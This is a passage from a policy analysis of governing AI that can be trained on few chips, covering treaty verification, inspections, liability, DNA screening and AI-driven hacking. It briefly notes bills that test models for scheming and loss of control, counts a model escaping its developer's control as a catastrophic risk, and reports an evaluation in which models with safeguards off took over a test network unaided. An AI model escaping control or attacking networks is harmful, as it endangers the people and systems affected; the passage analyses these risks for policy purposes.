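Past weapons programmes show how secret evidence can work when there is something physical to check. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, and only about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples showed that it had done so more than once. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to contain hidden nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The programme had been detected, but governments did not find a way to stop it, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

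Iran's secret uranium enrichment work became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group described a site at Natanz. Inspectors visited early the next year. Western agencies later discovered a second enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, and the American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. Both plants were large construction projects with specialised equipment and took years to build.

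The Soviet Union hid a much bigger programme. It joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its research through Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave nobody a right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

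Intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and later overestimated them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme far larger than Western agencies had realised. In 2002, perhaps determined not to miss another one, American analysts concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors found no evidence of this in about 700 inspections in the months before the invasion of March 2003, and an American-led search afterwards found no stockpiles.

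The closest precedent for a small hidden AI project is probably Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult. It made the nerve gas sarin at its own compound and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The CIA had not been following the group, although neighbours had complained of fumes and the Japanese police had begun to suspect it. Aum needed chemicals, a factory and many members. A few people training an AI on ordinary computers would need none of these, so they would probably be harder to detect.

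### How agencies share secrets

Intelligence agencies in different countries normally share information under originator control, also called the third-party rule. The agency that supplied the information can stop recipients from passing it on, sometimes even to their own oversight bodies. This protects sources, because a satellite image shows what the satellite can see, and a quotation from a private meeting may identify the person who repeated it.

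The rule can also prevent others from checking whether a source is honest. Before the Iraq war, an Iraqi refugee whom the Americans called "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed on reports of his claims but would not let the Americans question him. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, used the claim about the laboratories in a speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Curveball later admitted he had made it up.

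International inspectors can sometimes catch errors in the intelligence that governments give them. The IAEA has no spies, so it relies on governments for satellite images, documents and tips, which it compares with what its own inspectors find. Its staff must keep the material confidential and can face prosecution for leaking it. In early 2003, the United States gave it documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. Within weeks, the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were forgeries.

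Article X of the draft treaty would create a similar arrangement for AI. Each government could use its own satellites and signals interception (its "national technical means") and would promise not to interfere with anyone else's. A division of the treaty's technical body would collect declarations, tips from whistleblowers and intelligence from member states. The treaty would not require governments to spy for the division, because Scher and colleagues expect fear of superintelligence to motivate them anyway.

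But one part of Article X could discourage agencies from sharing. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered. If a British agency had an informant inside a secret Chinese laboratory, sending the informant's report to the technical body would mean sending it to China. Britain would probably tell only the United States, so the body would not get its best evidence. A workable treaty would need to let the body withhold from each country any information about that country.

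### Challenge inspections

If intelligence pointed to a particular site, a treaty member could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another country could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the requesting country would have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year, unless the council unanimously changed the limit.

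The wait would matter little for a large data centre, which nobody can move in a day. But sixteen H100s fit in two servers that a few people could load into a van, and the training method would fit on a memory stick. The searches at the gate could catch the servers only if officials arrived before the van left. The annual limit would also be a problem if there were many false alarms. If all 509 flagged groups in the earlier example were in one country, international inspectors would need more than 25 years to visit them, so they would have to rely on local police for most of the work.

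The council's voting rule is a more serious weakness because the United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but suspicion is a weaker safeguard than a right of entry. Scher and colleagues modelled the measure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

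Scher notes that nobody has ever used the right to a challenge inspection under that convention, although it has been in force since 1997. A government that asked for an inspection would have to reveal some of its evidence. If the inspectors found nothing, the government would be embarrassed and might face an inspection request in return. These drawbacks would be even greater in AI, where a suspect could delete or move the evidence quickly. The right may still deter some cheating, but there is no record of how well it works.

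### Sanctions, sabotage and threats

Under the draft treaty, a country accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, or there was no time for them, Article XII would allow cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on the project. A government that took such action would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

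Scher and colleagues cite several precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the plant at Fordow. American and British aircraft also bombed Iraq in 1998 after it stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors.

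Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in training runs and moving on, if necessary, to attacks on power supplies or data centres. Since every leading country would know this, none should try. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which no country attacks because it expects to be destroyed in return.

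The theory works only if rivals know that a project exists, where it is and how close it is to success. They could plausibly learn this about a data centre with 100,000 chips, but are much less likely to learn it about a dozen chips in a city apartment. Bombing the apartment would also kill neighbours without removing copies of the method stored elsewhere. Stuxnet worked because Iran needed months to replace its centrifuges, but a small AI project could replace its computers in days.

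Another danger is a mistaken attack. A government would be reckless to use force on evidence that is right only 2% of the time, but if it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

### The time left to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly governments would have to act. In the model, two countries pause AI development, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower cheats from the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its original lag because most of its progress came from copying the leader, which helps less as the gap closes.

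Both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause. A follower that begins cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Monitoring can make cheating unattractive even if it misses most violations. In Gan's example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, and a country that cheats undetected receives 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own development, and the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0. If the probability of detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p, which equals the payoff from complying when p is about 32%. At that detection probability, a country that cheated anyway would still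 have a 68% chance of succeeding.

Maintaining that 32% costs more as the time to respond shrinks, because inspectors have to work faster. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. A two-month delay in restarting after a discovery shortens the original limit to 10.9 months. An agreement that also verified equal safety research in both countries could last 25.5 months, still far short of the five-year pause in *Plan A*.

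Gan chose these payoffs and costs to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. If an AI race instead carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower would know it, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating for about the first six months, until safety research had made a race less dangerous.

An efficient training method would shorten the time available to respond much more than ordinary growth in computing power would. If it let a cheating country catch up in one month, monitoring would have to be 12 times as intense as at the start of the pause. Using Gan's figures, that monitoring would cost each country 10.3, while cooperation would gain it 1.5. The model also assumes that the cheater is a government with something to lose if its rival restarts, a threat that would do little to deter three people working in secret.

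## Which product rules and liability laws work without counting training compute?

Most AI developers want customers, so they will not hide. Governments can set rules for what these developers sell and make them pay for the harm it causes, without knowing how much computing power went into training. These laws could keep working if training needed little computing power. But lawmakers usually exempt firms below a minimum size, and those firms could then be the ones building dangerous systems.

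### Triggers other than compute

LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends definitions that are clear, track risk, resist evasion and can change with the technology. It considers tests of a model's capabilities a promising addition to compute thresholds.

An early version of SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model expected to match the performance that such models had in 2024, as *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains. Developers therefore could not have avoided the law by using a better algorithm to reach that performance with less compute. But the bill relied on developers to compare their own models, so in practice it would have missed a hobbyist who trained a powerful system at home and never tested it properly.

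Later American proposals relied more on compute. California's legislators narrowed SB 53 to exclude every model below its compute threshold, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), and removed the attorney general's power to adjust one of its definitions. A 2025 bill in Congress would have the Energy Department test models for scheming and loss of control, but Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

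The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can consider test scores, training data, the number of users and whether the model has at least 10,000 business users in the EU, so even a tiny company could face the strictest duties.

But the power applies only to general-purpose models, and Caputo asked in early 2025 whether that term covered GPT-3 or even GPT-2. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 include a rough test that again relies partly on compute. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like system, about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, is a fifth of that threshold. Officials could make an exception for such a system only if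 they knew about it.

Rules based on use depend less on how someone built the system. The AI Act has extra requirements for AI that helps run critical infrastructure or decides who gets a place at a school. A bank that used a home-trained AI to judge loan applications would have to meet them too. These rules would not cover a student who posted a general system online without giving it a specific purpose.

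Some laws set a threshold based on the number of users instead. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and sound, but only if their system has more than a million monthly users. This kind of threshold suits harms that grow with the audience, but it would not cover a three-person laboratory whose system had no users and could design a virus.

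The remaining option is to regulate developers by size. Companies rarely want to shrink, so a size threshold is harder to evade than a compute threshold. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes supervising large AI companies as a whole, with spending on AI research as one possible criterion. A supervisor could then examine what tests of a single model do not reveal, such as how the company protects its secrets. Small laboratories would be exempt by design.

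### The three bills in Congress

Three bills to regulate advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. None is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines training compute with company size. Its July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model would have to publish a safety plan and pay for yearly audits if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need reviews by licensed independent organisations.

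Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that a revenue test alone misses a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell. FRONTIER adds a spending test, but developers must meet both tests to enter the higher tiers. Safe Superintelligence could therefore spend billions without having to publish a safety plan, as long as it earned almost nothing.

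The brain-inspired laboratories described earlier would probably fall outside the law as well. Flourish has raised half of the $1 billion that a developer must spend to reach the spending threshold. Astera has promised $1 billion over a decade, or about $300 million over three years. Their models would probably also fall below the compute threshold. The July text lets the regulator raise these thresholds but never lower them, although it directs the regulator to consider advances in algorithms. If training became cheaper, the law would cover less and less, and officials could not correct this.

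Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced AI models. The SAFE AI Act covers frontier models, including those a company only uses internally. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improved. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

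The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. These powers help at the small-cluster stage only if they cover models trained with little compute. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude Byrnes's system, whose training compute is 5,000 times lower.

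Measuring compute in dollars does not help either. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill from July, covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at current prices. Running ten H100s for 23 days would cost about $19,000 at the typical rental price in August 2026 of about $3.40 an hour per chip.

The FRONTIER Act already contains a better trigger for emergencies. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, describes a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. These ways include giving people otherwise unavailable help with a biological weapon and escaping its developer's control. Congress could let officials stop any model that posed such a risk, whatever its size. Small developers would have no paperwork until someone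 found evidence of danger, but the evidence might come too late.

### When the government held back a model

American officials have already restricted specific models without a new law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a change in the Trump administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. In June, an executive order created voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to ArcaMax. The same month, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that led Anthropic to cut off all users. Because the order applied to two particular models, officials did not have to define dangerous models in general.

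According to Hashim and colleagues, the administration's approach now amounts to requiring approval before release, and MONITOR would make this official. But Mythos belonged to a well-known company that had publicly described the model's abilities. Officials could not send such an order to someone they had never heard of. An export control also leaves Americans free to use the model, unless the company withdraws it from everyone.

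### What existing law reaches

State governments and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, are already using general laws against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups.

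The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives. It relies on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which long predates modern AI but can still influence how a developer designs its models. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects possible changes to its model design.

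They would apply equally to a start-up selling a brain-like system trained on ten chips. But the states are suing over harm that they say has already happened, and their case depends on what OpenAI told its customers. Regulators would have a much weaker case against a researcher who gave a system away and promised nothing.

### How liability works

Liability means whoever causes harm must pay for it. In theory, this encourages developers to take care without officials telling them how. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the controversy over SB 1047, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. Victims of an AI accident would therefore depend mostly on general liability rules.

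Negligence is the most common of these liability laws. A victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If a $1 million test would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, it prevents $10 million of expected harm, and skipping it is probably negligent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a federal duty of care for AI firms in September. Under such a law, a victim would still have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury.

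Negligence law is poorly suited to brain-like AI because a developer isn't careless for omitting a precaution that nobody has invented. If Byrnes is right that nobody yet knows how to design a safe reward function, a victim could not point to a better one. The victim could argue that building the system at all was careless, but courts seldom consider negligence that broadly.

Under product liability law, a victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. In the United States, a victim who claims the design was defective usually also has to show that a safer design was possible, which can be difficult. American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's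 suicide.

The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly cover software and AI and have no compute threshold. But they exempt free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, which is how a hobbyist would probably release a new training method.

Strict liability goes further, because developers have to pay for harm even if they were careful. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes the same rule for AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Under his proposal, victims could recover full damages from any responsible party. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the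 worst cases.

The plan exempts systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. It also exempts systems below a compute limit, which would be at most 10^26 FLOP if the plan's example figures became law. The compute exemption would cover a brain-like system, so lawmakers worried about AI that can be trained with little compute should leave it out.

Aguirre's separate licensing tiers are more useful here. A developer would have to register before training a system strong in two of three qualities (autonomy, generality and intelligence), and get a safety plan approved if the system was strong in all three. But Aguirre describes MuZero, a 2019 program that taught itself board and video games, as strong in generality and intelligence. Programmers have published free versions of MuZero, so hobbyists who trained one might have to register.

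SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Victims might then no longer have to identify a better design, which would remove a major obstacle. They would still have to find a developer with enough money to pay damages.

### A developer with little to lose

Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets wants to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $500,000 precaution would reduce that chance to 0.1%. The precaution is clearly worth buying because it would prevent $90 million of expected harm, but the start-up can lose no more than its $2 million in assets.

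| | Start-up with $2 million | Company with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | $20,000 | $100 million |
| Expected payment with it | About $2,000 | $10 million |
| Saving from the precaution | About $18,000 | $90 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If liability is the only incentive, only the large company buys the precaution. Strict liability doesn't change the start-up's choice because, in the table, it already pays whenever harm occurs. Multiplying the damages by ten doesn't change it either, since the start-up would go bankrupt in both cases. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It gets worse as training gets cheaper, because a group no longer needs much money to build something dangerous.

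### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

Even the largest company would be judgment-proof against a big enough disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, tries to solve this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too great for anyone to pay for, or would leave no working court to order payment. Since courts could not award damages after such a disaster, Weil would have them award damages for the risk when a smaller, related accident happens.

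A system might have a 10% chance of a $50 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million of expected harm. If the court can collect only after the smaller accident, it has to add $1 billion in punitive damages to account for that harm, because a 10% chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $100 million. The developer then has reason to reduce the larger risk before anything goes wrong.

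This can work only if smaller accidents come first and have similar causes. A brain-like system that became superintelligent within months might not cause a useful warning accident. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 20 times the ordinary damages.

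Weil would also make developers buy insurance, which would do more to change the start-up's behavior. If the law required the start-up to carry $100 million of cover, a fair premium would be $1 million a year at a 1% annual risk of disaster and $100,000 at 0.1%. The precaution would cost $500,000 and save $900,000 a year in premiums, so cover worth 1% of the possible harm would be enough to change the start-up's decision. If the law required cover for the full $10 billion, the premium would be at least $10 million, which the start-up could not afford, so it could not operate legally.

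Nuclear power is a precedent for mandatory insurance. American plants must carry about $500 million of private insurance per site, and after a larger accident all reactor owners contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. But insurers know a lot about reactors and can inspect them. They have no accident records for brain-like AI, so they might refuse to cover it or set prices mostly by guesswork. A refusal would act as a ban imposed by private companies instead of elected governments.

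Insurance also works only if people buy it. About one in seven American drivers is uninsured, even though nearly every state requires insurance and license plates make cars easy to identify. A requirement to insure training runs would be harder to enforce, because nobody would notice an uninsured run at home.

### Systems that nobody sells

The main objection to product and liability laws is that a dangerous system might never become a product. If superintelligence follows the first impressive result as quickly as Byrnes expects, disaster could come while a company is still preparing to launch the system. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The system's owner might also be a foreign government, a criminal or someone anonymous, as Bitcoin's inventor still is.

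The usual reply is that most developers will build AI to make money. This is plausible for the first brain-like system, since start-ups such as Flourish have investors to satisfy. Such companies also have assets they could lose and directors who can be sued. Lawmakers can make rules apply before a sale, as SAFE would by testing models that companies use only internally. An insurance requirement could begin when a laboratory starts training a general learning system.

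The reply is weaker once the method is public. In the earlier example, 8,000 people tried a published method. If 95% of them wanted to sell something and obeyed the law, the other 400 would remain outside these rules, and one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Astera also shows that someone can finance this research for a decade without needing a product.

Governments could reach some of the 400 through the businesses they rely on. A website that hosts models or a company that rents out chips has assets and an address, even if its customer has neither. Sharing liability would give these businesses a reason to refuse suspicious customers. Hosting websites would probably also remove many harmless models, because checking each one would cost more than they earn from it.

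## How far could defences make up for a failure to prevent training?

Some people will train a dangerous system whatever the law says, but they usually need more than the AI to do harm. Making a virus takes DNA and a laboratory. Robbing a bank online takes a flaw in the bank's software and an account to receive the money. Governments can make these things harder to get without knowing who trained the AI or on how many chips. Building such defences takes years, so whether they are ready in time depends a lot on how long a dangerous capability stays with a few large companies before it spreads.

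### Who gets a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the main reason to expect some warning. The cost of training an AI to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and algorithms improved.

When AI takes less computing power to train, more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so whoever spends the most stays ahead (the performance effect). Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe described both effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) for AI that needs less data. When progress first makes a dangerous ability possible, only the largest developers can afford it. By the time individuals can afford it, the largest developers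 have better models, which they can use for defence.

A rough calculation shows how long this head start might last. Suppose a company first reaches an ability with 10^26 FLOP, about 330 times the 3 × 10^23 that a small group can manage with 32 H100s over a hundred days. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed r-fold a year, the group catches up after ln(330)/ln(r) years, which is 5.3 years if r is 3 and 1.4 years if r is 60. If chips' performance per dollar also doubled every two years, the 5.3 years would fall to four.

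The argument is much weaker for a new kind of AI discovered by a small group. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone can use each improvement, then point out that large companies often discover improvements first and keep them secret, which increases their lead. But a start-up could also keep its discovery secret from the large companies. If Byrnes is right that training a brain-like system takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 32 chips would be enough once the group had a working method.

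| How the capability arrives | Time defenders have before a small group can use it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary progress, 3-fold a year | About 5 years |
| Ordinary progress, 60-fold a year | About 17 months |
| A large company finds an efficient method and keeps it secret | Perhaps six months |
| A small group finds the method and publishes it | Almost none |
| A small group finds the method and keeps it secret | None, and the defenders start behind |

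Large companies would still have an advantage if the group published. By Byrnes's estimate of the computing power one copy needs, a company with 100,000 H100s could run about a million copies, while the group could run 320. Large companies would also get a head start of about a year if the critic of Byrnes's essay is right that the first versions would work only on huge clusters.

*A path to human autonomy*, an essay on LessWrong, treats general AI on a home computer as a worst case that society should prepare for. It estimates that even nationalising the leading AI companies would delay the spread of such systems by only two or three years, and argues that delay helps only if people use the time to prepare.

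Some defences take longer to build than a short head start would allow. In May 2025, President Trump ordered new rules on DNA purchases, which will not be fully in force until October 2027. Those 29 months would fit within a five-year head start but not a 17-month one.

### Screening DNA orders

Scientists who need a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. In DNA synthesis screening, the company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed they could make poliovirus from chemicals. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but its use was voluntary.

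In 2024 the United States made screening a condition of federal research funding, but relied mostly on suppliers' own assurances. The policy that replaced those rules on 5 November 2026 is stricter, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. Scientists with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), using a system tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for eight years. New benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must normally block any job that a tested screening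 system has not authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The largest gap is that the policy does not cover private laboratories or individuals. A privately funded start-up, or three people with a home-trained AI, could legally buy from a company that doesn't screen. Scientists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) point out several other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that someone could order many short pieces from different suppliers and join them together. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use or other ways of altering a pathogen's DNA. NIST may also lack the money to carry out its role.

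Congress could close the largest gap by combining two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier, as NTI wants. One proposal, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would apply to all companies selling to American customers and have them tested with fake orders for dangerous sequences, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies might also screen to keep their American customers.

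Even good screening would let some dangerous orders through. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a particular sequence. If an attacker orders it from three suppliers without knowing which ones screen, each order has a 28% chance of getting through. There is a 63% chance that at least one order arrives, but a 98% chance that at least one supplier notices. Screening would then be useful mainly as a warning, which the police would have to act on quickly. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from them without being noticed, which is why Sentinel Bio wants to keep that information hard to find.

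AI can also help people evade screening by designing proteins that do the same harm as a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental Google DeepMind watermark for AI-designed proteins, which could help suppliers decide which orders to trust. But the design tool has to add the watermark, and nobody could force people who train their own systems at home to include it.

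### Laboratory supplies and payments

Pilz and colleagues also suggest controls on laboratory equipment. These would have to be narrow, because hospitals and schools use incubators and centrifuges too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that enforcement is already failing to keep pace as harmful biological agents become technically easier to make. Atanda's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (2026) reports that American border officers can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

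Payment controls can limit what criminals gain from an attack. In 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank tried to transfer nearly $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped or reversed most of the transfers, but $81 million reached the Philippines. Banks could delay large payments to new accounts, and regulators could require cryptocurrency exchanges to freeze stolen money. These measures would not stop someone who wants to cause damage rather than make money. The payments an attacker makes to carry out the attack may also be too small to notice.

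### How cheap hacking has become

In December 2026, Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI) published the clearest evidence so far of how cheap a cyberattack can be. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Earlier test networks contained a weak point for the AI to find, but this one had none that the designers knew of. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still took it over without human help in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. At the newer model's price, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts.

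Progress has been very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The test, an attack on a small, weakly defended network, would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Nobody was defending the network in the Zero Energy test, so the result does not mean that anyone can break into a real company for $168. A real security team might notice an intruder during those 15 hours and disconnect the affected machines. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. On a different set of 226 challenges that used real systems, GPT-6 Astra failed at most of them, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It solved 86, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

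AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. But someone who trained a system at home would have no reason to add safeguards, so a test without them is more realistic for that case.

### Can defenders keep up?

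A company could run the same attack against its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year, then fix whatever weaknesses the AI found. AISI has tried such an attack on a test copy of its own research platform, using an AI agent that started with an ordinary researcher's access. The weaknesses it found were also present in the live version.

Software makers are also fixing flaws much faster. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). One fix can protect millions of users, which is a major advantage for defenders, but it protects only those who install it.

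Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that AI will help attackers more because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). For example, a hospital has to worry about an AI agent crashing its computers, while a criminal attacking it does not. Pilz and colleagues add that an automated defence may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates further risks.

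Events in autumn 2026 support Chismon. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that by late November the NCSC had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers often used cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Defenders had already had time to deal with these weaknesses, but many organisations had not done so.

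An attacker also needs to find only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Its maker finds and fixes 95, and an attacker with much less computing power has a 20% chance of finding each of the other five. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If the maker fixes 99, the attacker's chance falls to 20%. More computing power helps the defender, but the program is safe only if the search is nearly complete.

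Programmers can avoid some of this race by proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified. In 2009, Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, but AI could greatly reduce that effort. Such proofs rule out whole classes of attack, including ones nobody has thought of, but they don't help if the specification is wrong or an employee gives away a password.

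### Attacks that cost less than any defence

Defence looks weakest in biology. Scientists rebuilt horsepox for about $100,000, while a pandemic can do trillions of dollars of damage. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biotechnology strongly favours the attacker. In their example, an AI that predicts how proteins behave might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker model.

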